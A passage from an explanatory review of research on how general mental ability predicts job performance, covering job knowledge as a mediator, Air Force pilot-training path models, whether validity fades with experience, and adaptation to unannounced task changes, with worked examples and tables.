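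Most of the variation in performance ratings comes from factors other than ability, knowledge and proficiency. Borman and colleagues explained more than twice as much of the variation when they added variables such as achievement orientation, dependability, awards and problem behaviour. In a later sample of 493 to 631 first-tour soldiers, Borman, White and Dorsey (1995), in *Effects of Ratee Task Performance and Interpersonal Factors*, found that ability, knowledge and proficiency together accounted for 13% of the variance in supervisors' ratings and 7% in peers' ratings. Hunter and Schmidt (1996), in *Intelligence and Job Performance*, argue that differences in "citizenship behavior", such as willingness to help, are highly visible at work and make it harder for people to see the relation between intelligence and performance in their colleagues.

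*The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship* (2005) reports a small laboratory study in which two hundred undergraduates took a cognitive ability test and a written job knowledge test, then ran a computer simulation of truck dispatching. The knowledge test predicted their performance better than the ability test did, and knowledge mediated the effect of ability. All the students did the same task under the same conditions, so differences between workplaces can't explain the result. But the researchers measured how much each student knew and did not assign it, so, as in the field studies, some other trait could have made students both learn more and dispatch better.

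### The pilot-training study

Most of this research measured job knowledge and performance at the same time, so good performance may have led to greater job knowledge instead of resulting from it. *A Path Model of U.S. Air Force Pilot Training and Its Antecedents* (Ree, Carretta and Teachout, 1995) used data with a clearer time order, from the records of 3,428 officers who completed the Air Force's 53-week pilot course between 1981 and 1993.

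Before the course, every officer had taken the Air Force Officer Qualifying Test, a battery of 16 tests. Ree and colleagues estimated GMA from its seven verbal and quantitative tests. Two other tests measured what the officers already knew about flying. In one, they worked out an aircraft's position from pictures of its instruments. The other covered the principles and vocabulary of aviation.

The students took 11 written tests during the course, and their grades served as the measure of job knowledge. The early tests covered subjects such as aerodynamics and the systems of the first training aircraft, the subsonic T-37. The middle ones covered its instruments, navigation and mission planning, and the late ones prepared students for the supersonic T-38. The work samples were six check flights, three in each aircraft, in which an examiner awarded points for procedures such as retracting the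 landing gear at the right speed or flying a loop within set limits. One T-38 check flight required flying in formation at 400 knots with the wings as little as three feet apart. To avoid bias, examiners never graded students they had flown with on ordinary training days.

Any single grade was a poor measure. Students averaged between 95% and 98% on the written tests, which left little room for differences, and the estimated reliabilities of the grades and check flights ranged from .12 to .26. Ree and colleagues therefore combined the grades into factors, which capture what several grades have in common, and corrected for the Air Force having selected these students partly by their test scores. The correlations below are between factors. GMA correlates .33 with the factor for flying the first aircraft, but its correlation with any one check flight in that factor is only about .17, as calculated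 by the tracing rule.

| Cause | Effect | Correlation | Path coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMA | Prior knowledge | .62 | .62 |
| GMA | Early courses | .63 | .57 |
| Prior knowledge | Early courses | .45 | .10 |
| GMA | Middle courses | .55 | .00 |
| Early courses | Middle courses | .87 | .87 |
| GMA | Late courses | .61 | .13 |
| Middle courses | Late courses | .95 | .88 |
| GMA | Flying the first aircraft | .33 | .03 |
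| Middle courses | Flying the first aircraft | .56 | .54 |
| Late courses | Flying the second aircraft | .56 | .09 |
| Flying the first aircraft | Flying the second aircraft | .92 | .87 |

The coefficients in the last column are calculated from the study's correlations, taking at most two causes of each effect at a time. For example, the coefficient for GMA and the early courses is (.63 − .62 × .45) ÷ (1 − .62²) = .57. The full model's coefficients differ somewhat because it has more arrows.

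GMA affected flying almost entirely through knowledge. If it worked only through what students had learned by the middle of the course, its correlation with flying the first aircraft would be .55 × .56 = .31, and the actual correlation was .33. Ree and colleagues first included direct effects of GMA on both sets of check flights in their model. Neither effect was statistically significant, and the model fitted just as well without them.

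The lack of a direct effect contrasts with the direct effect of .31 in Hunter's civilian data. Ree and colleagues had expected this difference because military technical manuals and training programmes set out in detail how to perform a task, so a pilot who knows the procedure has less to work out. They also suggest that the lack of a direct effect may reflect how little flying the students had done. The first explanation agrees with Hunter's prediction about jobs that manuals can describe. If it is right, the pilot result is a poor guide to work without manuals.

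GMA had a clear direct effect on learning in the early courses, none in the middle ones, and a small one in the late ones, a pattern that surprised Ree and colleagues. Abler students did better in the middle courses only because they had learned more in the early ones. The effect of GMA on early learning (.63) times the effect of early learning on middle learning (.87) gives .55, exactly the correlation observed between GMA and middle grades. The pattern may arise because ability matters most when students start new material. The early courses introduced flying and the late ones a faster aircraft, while the middle ones built on what students had just learned about the T-37. But the middle and late grades correlate .95, which makes it hard to tell their causes apart, and the late effect of .13 is weak evidence for a general rule.

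A follow-up, *A Preliminary Evaluation of Causal-Models of Male and Female Acquisition*, fitted separate models for men and women in pilot training, because 98% of the original sample were men. GMA again acted directly on job knowledge and indirectly on flying skill. Its influence on flying skill was a little stronger for women, but the sample of women was too small to test the difference.

### Knowledge that people bring with them

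If ability works through job knowledge, an employer might do better to test that knowledge directly. Job-knowledge tests do predict performance well. Ree and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Dye, Reck and McDaniel of 502 validity coefficients from 363,528 people, in which these tests correlated on average .47 with training performance and .45 with job performance. But in the pilot data, students' prior knowledge of flying hardly affected what they learned in class.

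Prior knowledge correlates .45 with grades in the early courses, mostly because GMA affects both. GMA has a path of .62 to prior knowledge and .57 to the early courses, so by the tracing rule it accounts for .62 × .57 = .35 of the correlation. That leaves only .10 for prior knowledge itself, and Ree and colleagues found that this path was not significant in the full model. Knowledge scores are still useful for predicting grades, but candidates who already knew about aircraft did well in class mostly because they learned easily.

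Prior knowledge was more useful in the cockpit, where it directly affected performance on the early check flights. In an earlier study of about 5,400 Air Force aviation trainees, Olea and Ree found that GMA had a validity of .31 for pilots, and that adding job knowledge raised it by .08. Ree and colleagues still conclude that if the Air Force can test only one of the two, it should test GMA.

Earlier knowledge probably does help later learning. Knowledge from the early courses was by far the best predictor of grades in the middle ones, and several of the early courses were prerequisites for later ones. What candidates knew before training probably mattered little because the training taught everyone the basics from the beginning, so an initial lead soon disappeared. The lead should last longer where training assumes that newcomers already know the basics, or where there is no training. However,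 the early and middle grades come from the same kind of written test in the same school, which would raise the correlation between them even if one course did little to prepare students for the next.

### Causes that the models leave out

All these results assume that nothing outside the model raises both knowledge and performance, and the correlations can't test that assumption. Diligence, for example, could raise both. A student who works hard will study the manual and also rehearse his landings, so his knowledge and flying will improve together even if the knowledge doesn't help him fly.

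The pilot figures show how serious this could be. Take GMA, knowledge from the middle courses, and flying in the first aircraft. Now suppose that knowledge has no effect on flying. GMA has a direct path of .55 to knowledge and a direct path of .33 to flying, and an unmeasured trait, unrelated to GMA, has paths of .60 to knowledge and .63 to flying. By the tracing rule, knowledge and flying should correlate

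(.55 × .33) + (.60 × .63) = .56

That is exactly the observed correlation, and the other two correlations also match. So the same three correlations are consistent with GMA affecting flying only through knowledge and with none of its effect going through knowledge. The second explanation needs a hidden trait that affects both outcomes more strongly than GMA does, which is a strong assumption, and a weaker trait would account for only part of the .56. But neither the good fit nor the sample of 3,428 rules it out.

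Earlier flying experience could be one such cause. The Air Force considered it when selecting some candidates, but did not keep this information in its files. Such experience could raise both a candidate's score on the aviation tests and his grades in the first check flights, which might fully explain the direct effect of prior knowledge on flying. The correlation of .92 between flying the first aircraft and flying the second is also ambiguous. Ree and colleagues attribute it to skills learned in the T-37, since both aircraft require take-offs, landings and many of the same manoeuvres, but good coordination or steady nerves would also help a student in both.

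Pilot training can't have raised the students' GMA scores or their prior knowledge, because they took those tests before it began. By contrast, when researchers test experienced workers, it's always possible that the job raised their scores. The order of events is less clear during training, because students flew while they took classes, and only the last of the three check flights in the T-37 was sure to come after the middle courses. They may have learned some of what they knew by then about instruments and navigation from flying.

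The study also can't show who fails, because the analysis includes only officers who completed the course. About 22% of those who start don't finish, so Ree and colleagues estimate that some 4,400 officers began. If poor knowledge or poor flying forced the others out, the links among ability, knowledge and flying could be different in the full group.

An experiment could test the second half of the pathway, from job knowledge to performance, by giving extra teaching to a random half of a class and checking whether those students also flew better. Random assignment would make the two groups alike in diligence and previous experience, apart from chance differences. Nobody can randomly assign people their GMA, so the evidence for the first half, from GMA to job knowledge, is weaker. However, all the studies, which covered soldiers, civilian workers and pilots, found that more able people knew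 more about the job.

### Learning after the test

Ability can improve performance through job knowledge only if people keep learning after they take the test. A beginner's score is useful because it indicates how much he will learn from courses, colleagues and practice. If he has nothing to learn from, or no time to learn, the test loses the part of its validity that comes through knowledge. That would leave only the direct effect, which is .31 out of a total of .75 in the civilian figures and almost zero for the student pilots.

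## Does the prediction weaken as people gain practice?

If GMA improves performance mainly by helping people learn, its effect might fade once everybody has learned the job. Slow learners need more time but may end up just as good. Psychologists call this the convergence hypothesis. Laboratory experiments have supported something like it since the 1950s, at least for repetitive tasks. Studies of real jobs mostly contradict it. Among workers with ten years' experience, those with higher GMA still perform better on average. But in the largest set of military data, the correlation between GMA and performance falls by more than a third after the first year.

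The correlation between GMA and performance can fall even if less able people aren't catching up. Suppose that a new clerk one standard deviation above average in GMA handles 5 more files a day than an average clerk, and that the standard deviation of output is 10 files. The correlation is 5/10, or .50. A year later the lead is still 5 files, but the clerks have picked up different habits and the standard deviation of output has grown to 15, so the correlation has fallen to .33. The correlation can also stay the same while the gap narrows. If practice halves every difference between the new clerks, the lead shrinks to 2.5 files and the standard deviation to 5, and the correlation is still .50.

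### Fleishman's laboratory tasks

In *Changes in Factor Structure of a Complex Psychomotor Test* (1954), Fleishman and Hempel recorded people's scores at eight stages of practice on the Complex Coordination Test, in which a person moves an aircraft-style stick and rudder to match patterns of lights. They treated each stage as a separate test and used factor analysis, which looks for the common factors behind a set of correlations, to see what each stage shared with 18 other tests.

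Over a series of such experiments, Fleishman and his co-workers found that as people practised, their performance depended less on abilities that the outside tests also measured and more on something specific to the task. The best predictor of a late score was therefore another late score on the same task. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) describes this as general ability factors becoming less important with training while task-specific factors become more important.

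These were tests of coordination, and the "general" abilities in them included spatial and perceptual skills as well as reasoning, so the results are only indirect evidence about GMA. A British thesis, *An investigation of the factor-analytic approach to the determination of abilities* (1981), concluded that Fleishman's findings came partly from the approximate methods of factor analysis he used. The correlations also don't show whether practice changes which abilities the task requires or changes the people, so that a test taken before practice no longer describes them. The thesis concluded that a good theory would have to allow for both.

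### Ackerman's three phases

Phillip Ackerman's 1988 explanation, as summarised by Hambrick (1998), is that different abilities determine performance at successive phases of learning a skill, such as typing.

In the first phase, a typist has to understand the instructions, remember where the keys are and work out a method. This takes attention and reasoning, so GMA predicts who does well. In the second phase, the typist knows what to do and is getting faster. The best predictor is then perceptual speed, which psychologists measure with simple tests such as comparing two strings of letters as quickly as possible. In the third phase, the typist types without conscious thought. The remaining differences between typists come mostly from psychomotor ability, meaning the speed and accuracy of movement. Ackerman (1989) set out the same scheme in a report on his research programme.

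Ackerman limited the decline in GMA's predictive power to consistent tasks, in which the same signal always requires the same response. Typing is consistent because the key for A always produces an A. If someone rearranged the keyboard every hour, no amount of practice would make typing automatic, and GMA should go on predicting who types well. The idea comes from Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin, who distinguished controlled processing, which is slow and takes attention, from automatic processing, which develops only with consistent practice. Hambrick (1998) summarises a later paper in which Ackerman applied the distinction to a simulation of air traffic control. Such a complex task has some consistent parts, such as entering a command, and some that vary, such as deciding which aircraft should land first. GMA could stop predicting performance on the consistent parts while still predicting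 it on the parts that vary.

On some complex tasks, the relation even grows stronger with practice. *Ability determinants of complex skill acquisition* reports an experiment in which trainees learned a complex task either individually or in pairs. In both conditions, the relation between cognitive ability and performance grew stronger over the training sessions. The researchers had predicted this from an extension of Ackerman's theory in which people go through the phases of learning repeatedly. The result suggests that, even in the laboratory, the relation does not always weaken with practice.

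### Murphy's transition and maintenance stages

In 1989 the psychologist Kevin Murphy applied a similar idea to whole jobs. He distinguished transition stages, when a worker is new or the main duties have changed, from maintenance stages, when the worker has mastered the duties and does them largely by habit. Workers in a transition stage have to learn new procedures and make decisions without experience to guide them, so GMA should matter a great deal. In a maintenance stage it should matter less, and personality and motivation should matter more.

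A worker's stage doesn't depend only on time in the job. A machinist with fifteen years' experience returns to a transition stage when the firm replaces his lathe with a computer-controlled one, while an assembler may reach the maintenance stage within weeks and stay there for years. On Murphy's account, validity at any time should therefore depend on how many workers are dealing with something new, so it need not keep falling with experience.

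### Civilian jobs

In his 1986 doctoral thesis, Michael McDaniel used the GATB database to test whether the prediction weakens with experience. He grouped 16,058 workers by experience, with about 1,000 people in most groups. The correlation between workers' general scores and their supervisors' ratings fell somewhat as experience rose. Hambrick and colleagues report that it was still .20, or .29 after correction, among workers with more than ten years' experience. Correcting only for unreliable ratings, with the reliability of .60 that Hunter assumed, raises the .20 to .26.

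In *The Stability of Validity Coefficients Over Time* (2001), Farrell and McDaniel used the same database to test Ackerman's theory. The theory predicts that in consistent jobs, the validity of GMA falls with experience, while the validity of perceptual speed first rises and then falls. The database had no direct measure of how consistent each job was, so they counted a job as consistent if it was low in complexity or, in a separate analysis, if it required a high tolerance for repetition.

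The results gave Ackerman's theory only mixed support. This may be partly because of the substitutes, since a job can be simple but varied, like a handyman's, or repetitive but demanding, like reading X-rays. GMA still predicted performance among the most experienced workers, with an average correlation of .25 (.34 after correction), compared with .15 (.20 after correction) for perceptual speed.

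Both analyses rely on supervisors' ratings, and a supervisor may judge a newcomer more leniently than a veteran. Military studies avoid much of this problem because they include hands-on tests.

### Military jobs

Schmidt, Hunter, Outerbridge and Goff (1988) studied the same 1,474 soldiers whose job knowledge and work samples Schmidt and colleagues had analysed two years earlier. The soldiers were tank repairmen, tank crewmen, supply specialists and cooks. The correlation between AFQT scores and work-sample performance stayed between .38 and .42 up to five years' experience. Correlations between AFQT scores and supervisors' ratings varied more, from .18 to .36, but showed no clear trend.

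Beyond five years, the gap between abler and less able soldiers did seem to narrow on most measures. This group averaged between 9.5 and 13 years of experience, depending on the job, so the change could have come at almost any time after the fifth year. The statistical evidence for convergence is also weak. Schmidt and colleagues ran twelve tests of whether the effect of ability changed with experience. Only one was significant, and they could not clearly interpret it as convergence. If the tests were independent and ability had the same effect at every level of experience, the chance of at least one false positive in twelve would be 1 − .95¹², or 46%. But each job had only about 370 soldiers on average, so the tests could easily have missed a modest decline in the effect of ability.

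The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* describes a much larger project, with 7,093 people in 23 jobs. The median correlation between AFQT scores and hands-on performance was .26, or .38 after correction for range restriction. The report also compares average performance across four bands of AFQT scores, from the 10th to 30th percentile up to the 65th to 99th. In the first year of service, the bands differed by as much as 10 points, or one standard deviation of performance. In later years the difference was 5 or 6 points, but even after more than three years the lowest band had not reached the highest band's first-year level.

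Hambrick and colleagues analysed a larger set of the project's data, covering 10,088 people in 31 jobs. The last column below uses the same conversion as the earlier table of validities.

| Time in service | People | Correlation of AFQT with hands-on performance | Chance of above-average performance for a person one standard deviation above average in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 months | 747 | .34 | 64% |
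| 13–24 months | 5,234 | .21 | 59% |
| 25–36 months | 2,338 | .19 | 58% |
| 37 months or more | 1,769 | .22 | 59% |

The correlation's fall from .34 to .21 is too large to attribute to chance. After that, the correlation barely changes. When Hambrick and colleagues split the last group into finer intervals, the longest being more than seven years, the correlation rose again, but these groups were small, so the estimates were imprecise.

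Hambrick and colleagues also fitted one equation to all 10,088 people. It predicts hands-on performance from AFQT score, experience (on a logarithmic scale, so that early months count for more) and an interaction term, which lets the effect of ability change as experience rises. With all variables in standard deviations, the coefficients are .210 for ability, .167 for experience and −.023 for the interaction. The effect of ability is therefore about .23 for people one standard deviation below average in experience and about .19 for people one standard deviation above it. The interaction explains only 0.05% of the variance in performance, and the researchers call the effect virtually nil.

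The interaction is small, even though the correlation drops so much after the first year, because the equation fits a single smooth trend and only 7% of the people were in their first year. The other 93% show hardly any trend, and they largely determine the result. Even at two standard deviations below average experience, the estimated effect of ability is only about .26. The equation is a fair summary of how validity changes over several years of service, but a poor guide to validity when people are new.

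### The convergence hypothesis, job by job

Pooling 31 jobs could create a false trend. Suppose ability predicts performance better in electronics repair than in cooking, and most of the first-year workers tested were repairers while most of the experienced ones were cooks. The pooled correlation would then fall with experience even if the correlation within each job stayed constant.

Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2024), in *The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable*, tested the interaction between general mental ability and experience separately in each of 31 jobs, then combined the results in a meta-analysis. The interactions were near zero, and they found no evidence that ability predicts performance less well as experience increases. According to a summary of the same title by Riot IQ, which makes an online intelligence test, constant validity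 was the most common result among the jobs, and in many of them, especially in the Navy and Air Force, time in service predicted performance better than ability did.

This is good evidence against the idea that experience gradually makes ability irrelevant. However, it doesn't replicate the 2019 analysis, because it uses the same 10,088 people. An interaction term within each job can also miss an early drop, because few of the people tested were in their first year. An average job would have had only about 24 first-year workers.

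Earlier reviews reached similar conclusions about long-term validity. In *On the myth and the reality of the temporal validity degradation*, Reeve and Bonaccio (2011) combined evidence from several branches of psychology. They accepted that validity might decline somewhat over long intervals but found no sign of a large decline.

Research on experts in games, music, medicine and aviation is less helpful. Hambrick and colleagues list fifteen studies that tested whether ability matters less among the more skilled. Three found that it does, ten did not, and two were mixed or unclear. But many of the ten were too small to be conclusive. In one study of a simulated surgical task, spatial ability correlated .39 with skill among 48 surgeons with little experience and .02 among 45 with a lot. The study still counts among the ten because the difference between the two correlations fell just short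 of statistical significance (p = .067).

The largest of the fifteen, a meta-analysis of chess, did find a decline. Reasoning ability correlated .33 with skill among unranked players and .10 among ranked ones. But nearly all the unranked players were young and nearly all the ranked ones adults, and researchers measured the skill of the two groups differently.

### Why laboratory and field results differ

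Task consistency explains part of the disagreement. Fleishman's apparatus presented the same kind of problem throughout the experiment, so people could learn to respond automatically. Few jobs are that consistent. A cook chops vegetables the same way every day but also has to cope with a late delivery or a broken oven. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that GMA may stop affecting performance on the consistent parts of a job but still affect it on the variable parts. GMA would then predict overall performance less well with practice but would still predict it to some extent, much as in the military data.

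People also keep meeting new problems in their jobs, and some studies of expertise suggest that ability can still help with these after long practice. Sight-reading means playing a piece of music without having practised it, so even an accomplished pianist faces something new each time. Meinz and Hambrick (2010) found that working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, explained 7.4% of the differences in sight-reading beyond the 45% that practice explained. The effect was similar for pianists who had practised a little and those who had practised a lot. By contrast, Hambrick and others (2012) asked 67 people to map the bedrock of an area from its visible outcrops, and found that spatial ability helped only those who knew less geology, presumably because the others could recognise what they saw.

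The most suggestive study, by Masunaga and Horn (2001), covered 263 players of the board game Go. When players chose the best move in positions they had not seen before, reasoning ability correlated with success at .21 among beginners, .33 among intermediate players, .27 among experts and .18 among professionals. These correlations do not differ significantly. Yet within the same groups, reasoning ability did not correlate significantly with rank. Hambrick and colleagues propose that in real games a skilled player can steer towards familiar positions, where reasoning matters less. Range restriction could also explain the lack of a significant correlation with rank, since ranks vary little within each group.

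Laboratory and field studies also cover different periods of learning. A laboratory experiment begins with the first attempt and may last only hours or days. Military personnel in the 0–12 month group had already completed basic training and learned their trade. If validity falls fastest at the beginning, the field studies miss most of the decline.

Workers are also more likely to leave than experimental subjects, who mostly stay to the end. If the worst performers quit or lose their jobs, the narrower range of performance among the rest lowers the correlation. If the worst-performing fifth left, it would fall from .34 to about .27. Roughly the worst half would have to leave to produce the whole drop to .21, which is implausible among people who have enlisted for several years. Departures may therefore explain some of the first-year drop, but they don't explain why validity then persists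 in jobs, because they would tend to lower it.

Finally, the laboratory studies follow the same people as they practise, while the field studies mostly compare different people at one time. Workers with four years' service joined earlier than the beginners, perhaps under different entry standards, and many had chosen to stay. These differences could create or hide a trend. Testing the same workers every few months from their first day would resolve much of this uncertainty.

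### Forecasting performance in new work

The first-year correlation matters most to an employer hiring someone new to a job. But most of the early GATB studies were concurrent, and over 90% of the people in the military data had served for more than a year. If validity is highest at the start, averages from such studies underestimate how well GMA predicts a beginner's performance. The underestimate is large in the military data, since .34 is about 1.6 times .21.

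Multiplying other validity coefficients by 1.6 would be rash, though. The first-year figure comes from 747 people in one project and has a 95% confidence interval of about .28 to .40. Schmidt and colleagues found no comparable early drop among the soldiers they studied, and McDaniel's civilian data show only a mild decline.

The plateau may matter as much to an employer as the drop, because most people stay in a job for more than a year. In the earlier example of a $40,000 job, where the employer hires the top half of applicants, a validity of .34 gives a gain of about $4,400 per hire in the first year. Validities of .19 to .22 give $2,400 to $2,800 in each later year, so the gains from two later years together exceed the first year's. This assumes that the standard deviation of output in dollars stays the same, which it may not, since experienced workers often do more valuable work.

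The plateau is harder to interpret when the work changes. A correlation of about .20 among experienced workers could mean that ability has a small, steady effect on them all, perhaps because the more able ones learned more about the job early and kept their lead. On Murphy's account, it could also come from a minority whose work has recently changed. If 40% of workers were in a transition stage, where the correlation was .35, and the rest were in a maintenance stage, where it was .10, the overall correlation would be about (.40 × .35) + (.60 × .10) = .20.

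If the plateau reflects accumulated knowledge, ability will help experienced workers less on an unfamiliar task where that knowledge no longer applies. If it reflects recurring novelty, validity should rise again towards its first-year level whenever the work changes. The military data can't show which explanation is right, because they group people by time in service and not by how recently their duties changed.

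## Does ability predict who copes when a task changes without warning?

When researchers change the rules of a practised task without telling participants, people with higher GMA tend to do better afterwards, but their performance also drops more at the moment of the change than that of people with lower GMA. These findings come from different experiments and can both be true. The experiments are the closest human evidence on work that is new to everyone, because nobody teaches participants the new rules. They also bear on whether GMA becomes a better predictor again when experienced workers' duties change, a question the military data left open.

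### How the experiments work

Participants first practise a task, usually on a computer. After a set time or number of attempts, the researchers change the requirements and compare performance before and after. Stasielowicz (2024), in *Focus on Opportunities and Adaptive Performance*, lists radar simulations, video games and preparing presentation slides among the tasks used.

In a hypothetical radar task, people judge whether each approaching aircraft is dangerous and then learn whether they were right. At first the fast aircraft are dangerous, but halfway through, without warning, the low-flying ones become dangerous instead. Participants then have to notice that their usual judgments have started to fail, work out why, find a new rule and stop applying the old one. Announcing the change would remove the first of these steps and much of the second.

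Scores from before the change matter as much as scores from after it. Someone who does well under the new rules may have adapted well, or may have been so far ahead before the change that they still lead after a large drop in their score.

### Ability before and after the change

In *Adaptability to changing task contexts*, LePine, Colquitt and Erez (2000) had 73 students each make 75 decisions and changed the rules for a correct decision after the 25th and the 50th. Students with higher cognitive ability made better decisions, and this effect grew after the rules changed.

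The growth in ability's effect is more informative than the fact that ability still predicted performance. Suppose ability correlates .40 with performance before the change, and performance before the change correlates .70 with performance after it. If ability helped after the change only through skill that people had already built up, the tracing rule from path analysis gives a correlation of .40 × .70 = .28 between ability and later performance. Carried-over skill can therefore keep the correlation positive but can't increase it, so a larger effect suggests that ability was also helping people deal with the new rules.

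Ability could help partly by making the change easier to notice. Suppose a student was right 80% of the time under the old rules and is right 50% of the time under the new ones. An error is then 2.5 times as likely as before, and a correct answer is 0.625 times as likely. A perfect reasoner who multiplied these ratios from one decision to the next would need about 13 decisions on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 that something had changed. For a student who was right only 60% of the time before, the same calculation gives nearly 150 decisions. People who have learned a task well can therefore detect a change in the rules sooner than people who were already making many errors.

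The correlation may have grown for other reasons. In the experiment with trainees who worked alone or in pairs, ability became a better predictor as training went on. The same might have happened here even without a rule change, and only a comparison group that kept the old rules could exclude that possibility. First attempts at a task can also be erratic, which makes early scores less reliable and lowers their correlation with ability. If the true correlation is .40 throughout, but the reliability of the scores rises from .50 in the first block of decisions to .80 in a later one, the observed correlation will rise from .28 to .36.

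LePine and colleagues also measured two personality traits, openness to experience (curiosity and interest in new ideas) and conscientiousness. Neither had a significant effect until the rules changed. After that, students high in openness made better decisions, as the researchers expected, but unexpectedly, so did students low in conscientiousness. When the researchers split conscientiousness into its parts, they found that the harm came from dependability (order, dutifulness and deliberation), not from competence, achievement striving or self-discipline. Perhaps orderly and dutiful students took longer to give up a procedure that had served them well.

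These results fit only half of Murphy's account of transition and maintenance stages. GMA mattered more when the work was new, as he predicted, but personality, which he expected to matter in routine work, had an effect only after the task changed. Dependability probably helps in many stable jobs, but an employer who selects for it may be choosing people who find abrupt rule changes harder.

LePine (2003), in *Team adaptation and postchange performance*, found much the same pattern in a later experiment with 73 teams. After an unforeseen change, teams performed better if their members were higher in cognitive ability, achievement and openness and lower in dependability, partly because such teams adapted their role structure (who does what). Before the change, none of these traits, including cognitive ability, had a detectable effect on team performance.

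### The discontinuous growth model

An average over 25 decisions combines the immediate effect of a change with any relearning afterwards. Lang and Bliese (2009), in *General mental ability and two types of adaptation to unforeseen change*, separated the two with a discontinuous growth model, which fits one line to each person's scores before the change and another to their scores after it. The second line can start at a different height and have a different slope.

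In a simple form, the model for one person's score in a given session is

score = b₀ + b₁T + b₂C + b₃R + error

T, C and R are counters that the researcher fills in. With four sessions on each side of the change, they look like this:

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (practice under the old rules) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C (has the change happened?) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
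| R (practice under the new rules) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The coefficient b₀ is basal performance, the level at which the person starts. b₁ is skill acquisition, the points gained per session under the old rules. b₂ is transition adaptation, the change in score from the last session under the old rules to the first under the new ones. It is usually negative, and a value closer to zero means the person adapted better. b₃ is reacquisition adaptation, the points gained per session under the new rules.

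Every person has their own four coefficients, so a researcher can ask whether GMA predicts any of them. For the transition, the equation is

b₂ = g₀ + g₁ × GMA + individual deviation

where g₀ is the loss of someone with average GMA, if researchers score GMA so that the average is zero. If g₁ is positive, abler people lose less. If it is negative, they lose more.

Lang and Bliese studied performance on a complex decision-making task that changed without warning. People with higher general mental ability (GMA) tended to suffer a larger immediate loss in performance (transition adaptation). The researchers found no evidence that GMA was related to relearning after the change (reacquisition adaptation).

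### Losing more and still doing better

This does not necessarily contradict LePine and colleagues' finding that abler students did better after a change. LePine and colleagues measured how well people performed under the new rules, while Lang and Bliese measured how far people's performance fell and how quickly it improved afterwards.

In an invented example, Ana has high GMA and Ben has average GMA. Ana starts at 40 points and gains 8 a session, while Ben starts at 38 and gains 3. When the rules change, Ana loses 15 points and Ben loses 10. After that, both gain 4 points a session.

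| Session | Ana | Ben | Ana's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 2 | 48 | 41 | 7 |
| 3 | 56 | 44 | 12 |
| 4 | 64 | 47 | 17 |
| *Rules change* | | | |
| 5 | 49 | 37 | 12 |
| 6 | 53 | 41 | 12 |
| 7 | 57 | 45 | 12 |
| 8 | 61 | 49 | 12 |

Ana loses 50% more points than Ben when the rules change and recovers no faster, which is the pattern Lang and Bliese found. But she still scores higher than he does in every session under the new rules. The change cuts her lead from 17 points to 12, yet her average lead is larger after the change (12 points) than before it (9.5 points), because the earlier average includes the first sessions, when she was barely ahead. So ability can have a larger average effect after a change even though the change itself shrinks the lead.

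The same answer follows from the model's formula, in which a person's average over the four sessions after the change is b₀ + 3b₁ + b₂ + 1.5b₃. Ana's higher start adds 2 points to her lead, three steps of faster learning add 15, her larger loss subtracts 5, and recovery adds nothing, for a total of 12. The same components go into a correlation, although a correlation is a different measure from a lead in points.

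The size of the loss depends on how the researcher defines it. In some versions of the model, T keeps increasing after the change, so the transition coefficient compares the first score under the new rules with the score the person would have reached if the old trend had continued. Ana then loses 23 points, because she was heading for 72, and Ben loses 13. The last coefficient becomes the difference between the new rate of learning and the old one, which is −4 for Ana and +1 for Ben. This would make Ana appear to relearn worse than Ben, though both gain 4 points a session. Losses can also be measured as percentages. Ana loses 23% of her session 4 score and Ben loses 21%, so most of the difference between them disappears.

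Which result matters depends on the decision. An employer who wants the best performance after a change should prefer Ana, who is ahead throughout. A manager who has to keep a service running on the day of the change has to worry about the drop in her score, because the plans may assume her usual 64 points and she will deliver 49.

### Why would abler people lose more?

One explanation is that abler people have more to lose. If GMA works mainly by helping people acquire knowledge, as the research on job knowledge suggests, abler people will have learned more about the old rules before the change, so more of what they know will become useless. In the extreme case, the change makes all practice worthless and everyone returns to where they started. Ana would then fall 24 points to 40, and Ben 9 points to 38. If this explanation is right, a large loss reflects earlier success, and the abler person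 shouldn't fall behind the less able one.

Another explanation is that abler people develop strategies that fit the old rules too closely. In the radar task, for example, speed and height might be unrelated, with half the aircraft fast and half flying low. One operator has worked out that only speed matters and judges every aircraft by it. Another hasn't, and picks speed or height at random each time. Under the old rules, the first is right every time and the second 75% of the time. When height becomes the only thing that matters, the first operator's accuracy drops to 50% while the second's stays at 75%, so the better performer does fall behind, at least until she notices the change.

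An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding a group of beginners who start under the new rules. If practised people only lose the benefit of what they had learned, they should do no worse after the change than these beginners. If they do worse, their old strategies are getting in the way. LePine and colleagues found that more able students made better decisions overall once the rules had changed, which counts against a long period of interference in that group. But an average over many decisions could easily hide a few bad ones at the start.

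The loss could also come from pressure. *General Mental Ability and Goal Type as Antecedents of Recurrent Adaptive Task Performance* builds on the finding that general mental ability (GMA) may not predict adaptation as it predicts ordinary performance, and draws on the idea of choking, or performing worse than expected. It proposes that the effect of GMA on adaptation depends on the type of goal a person has. Psychologists often distinguish between trying to reach a certain score and trying to learn how a task works. Someone used to high scores might be rattled by a sudden drop, whereas someone trying to understand the task can treat the errors as information. The paper also suggests that the effect of GMA may change as people experience more unexpected changes. If so, a laboratory test with only one unexpected change may be a poor guide to performance in a workplace where such changes are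 common.

The kind of practice before the change should also matter. According to Ackerman's theory, practising a consistent task produces automatic responses. These are fast, but they should also be harder to stop when they become wrong. People who practised a more varied task would still be paying attention and might notice the change sooner. Walkowiak (2020), in a doctoral thesis at Maastricht University, studied this question in an air traffic control experiment on task consistency and unforeseen change, and addressed the complexity of the work environment as a separate question.

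Consistency could affect the role of GMA in either direction. If everyone has practised a simple task until it is automatic, more able people may have little extra skill to lose, so they should lose about as much as others when the task changes. If the task is so complex that only the most able people have mastered it, they should lose the most. The relation that Lang and Bliese found may therefore depend on how hard their task was and how well people had learned it.

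### The wider literature

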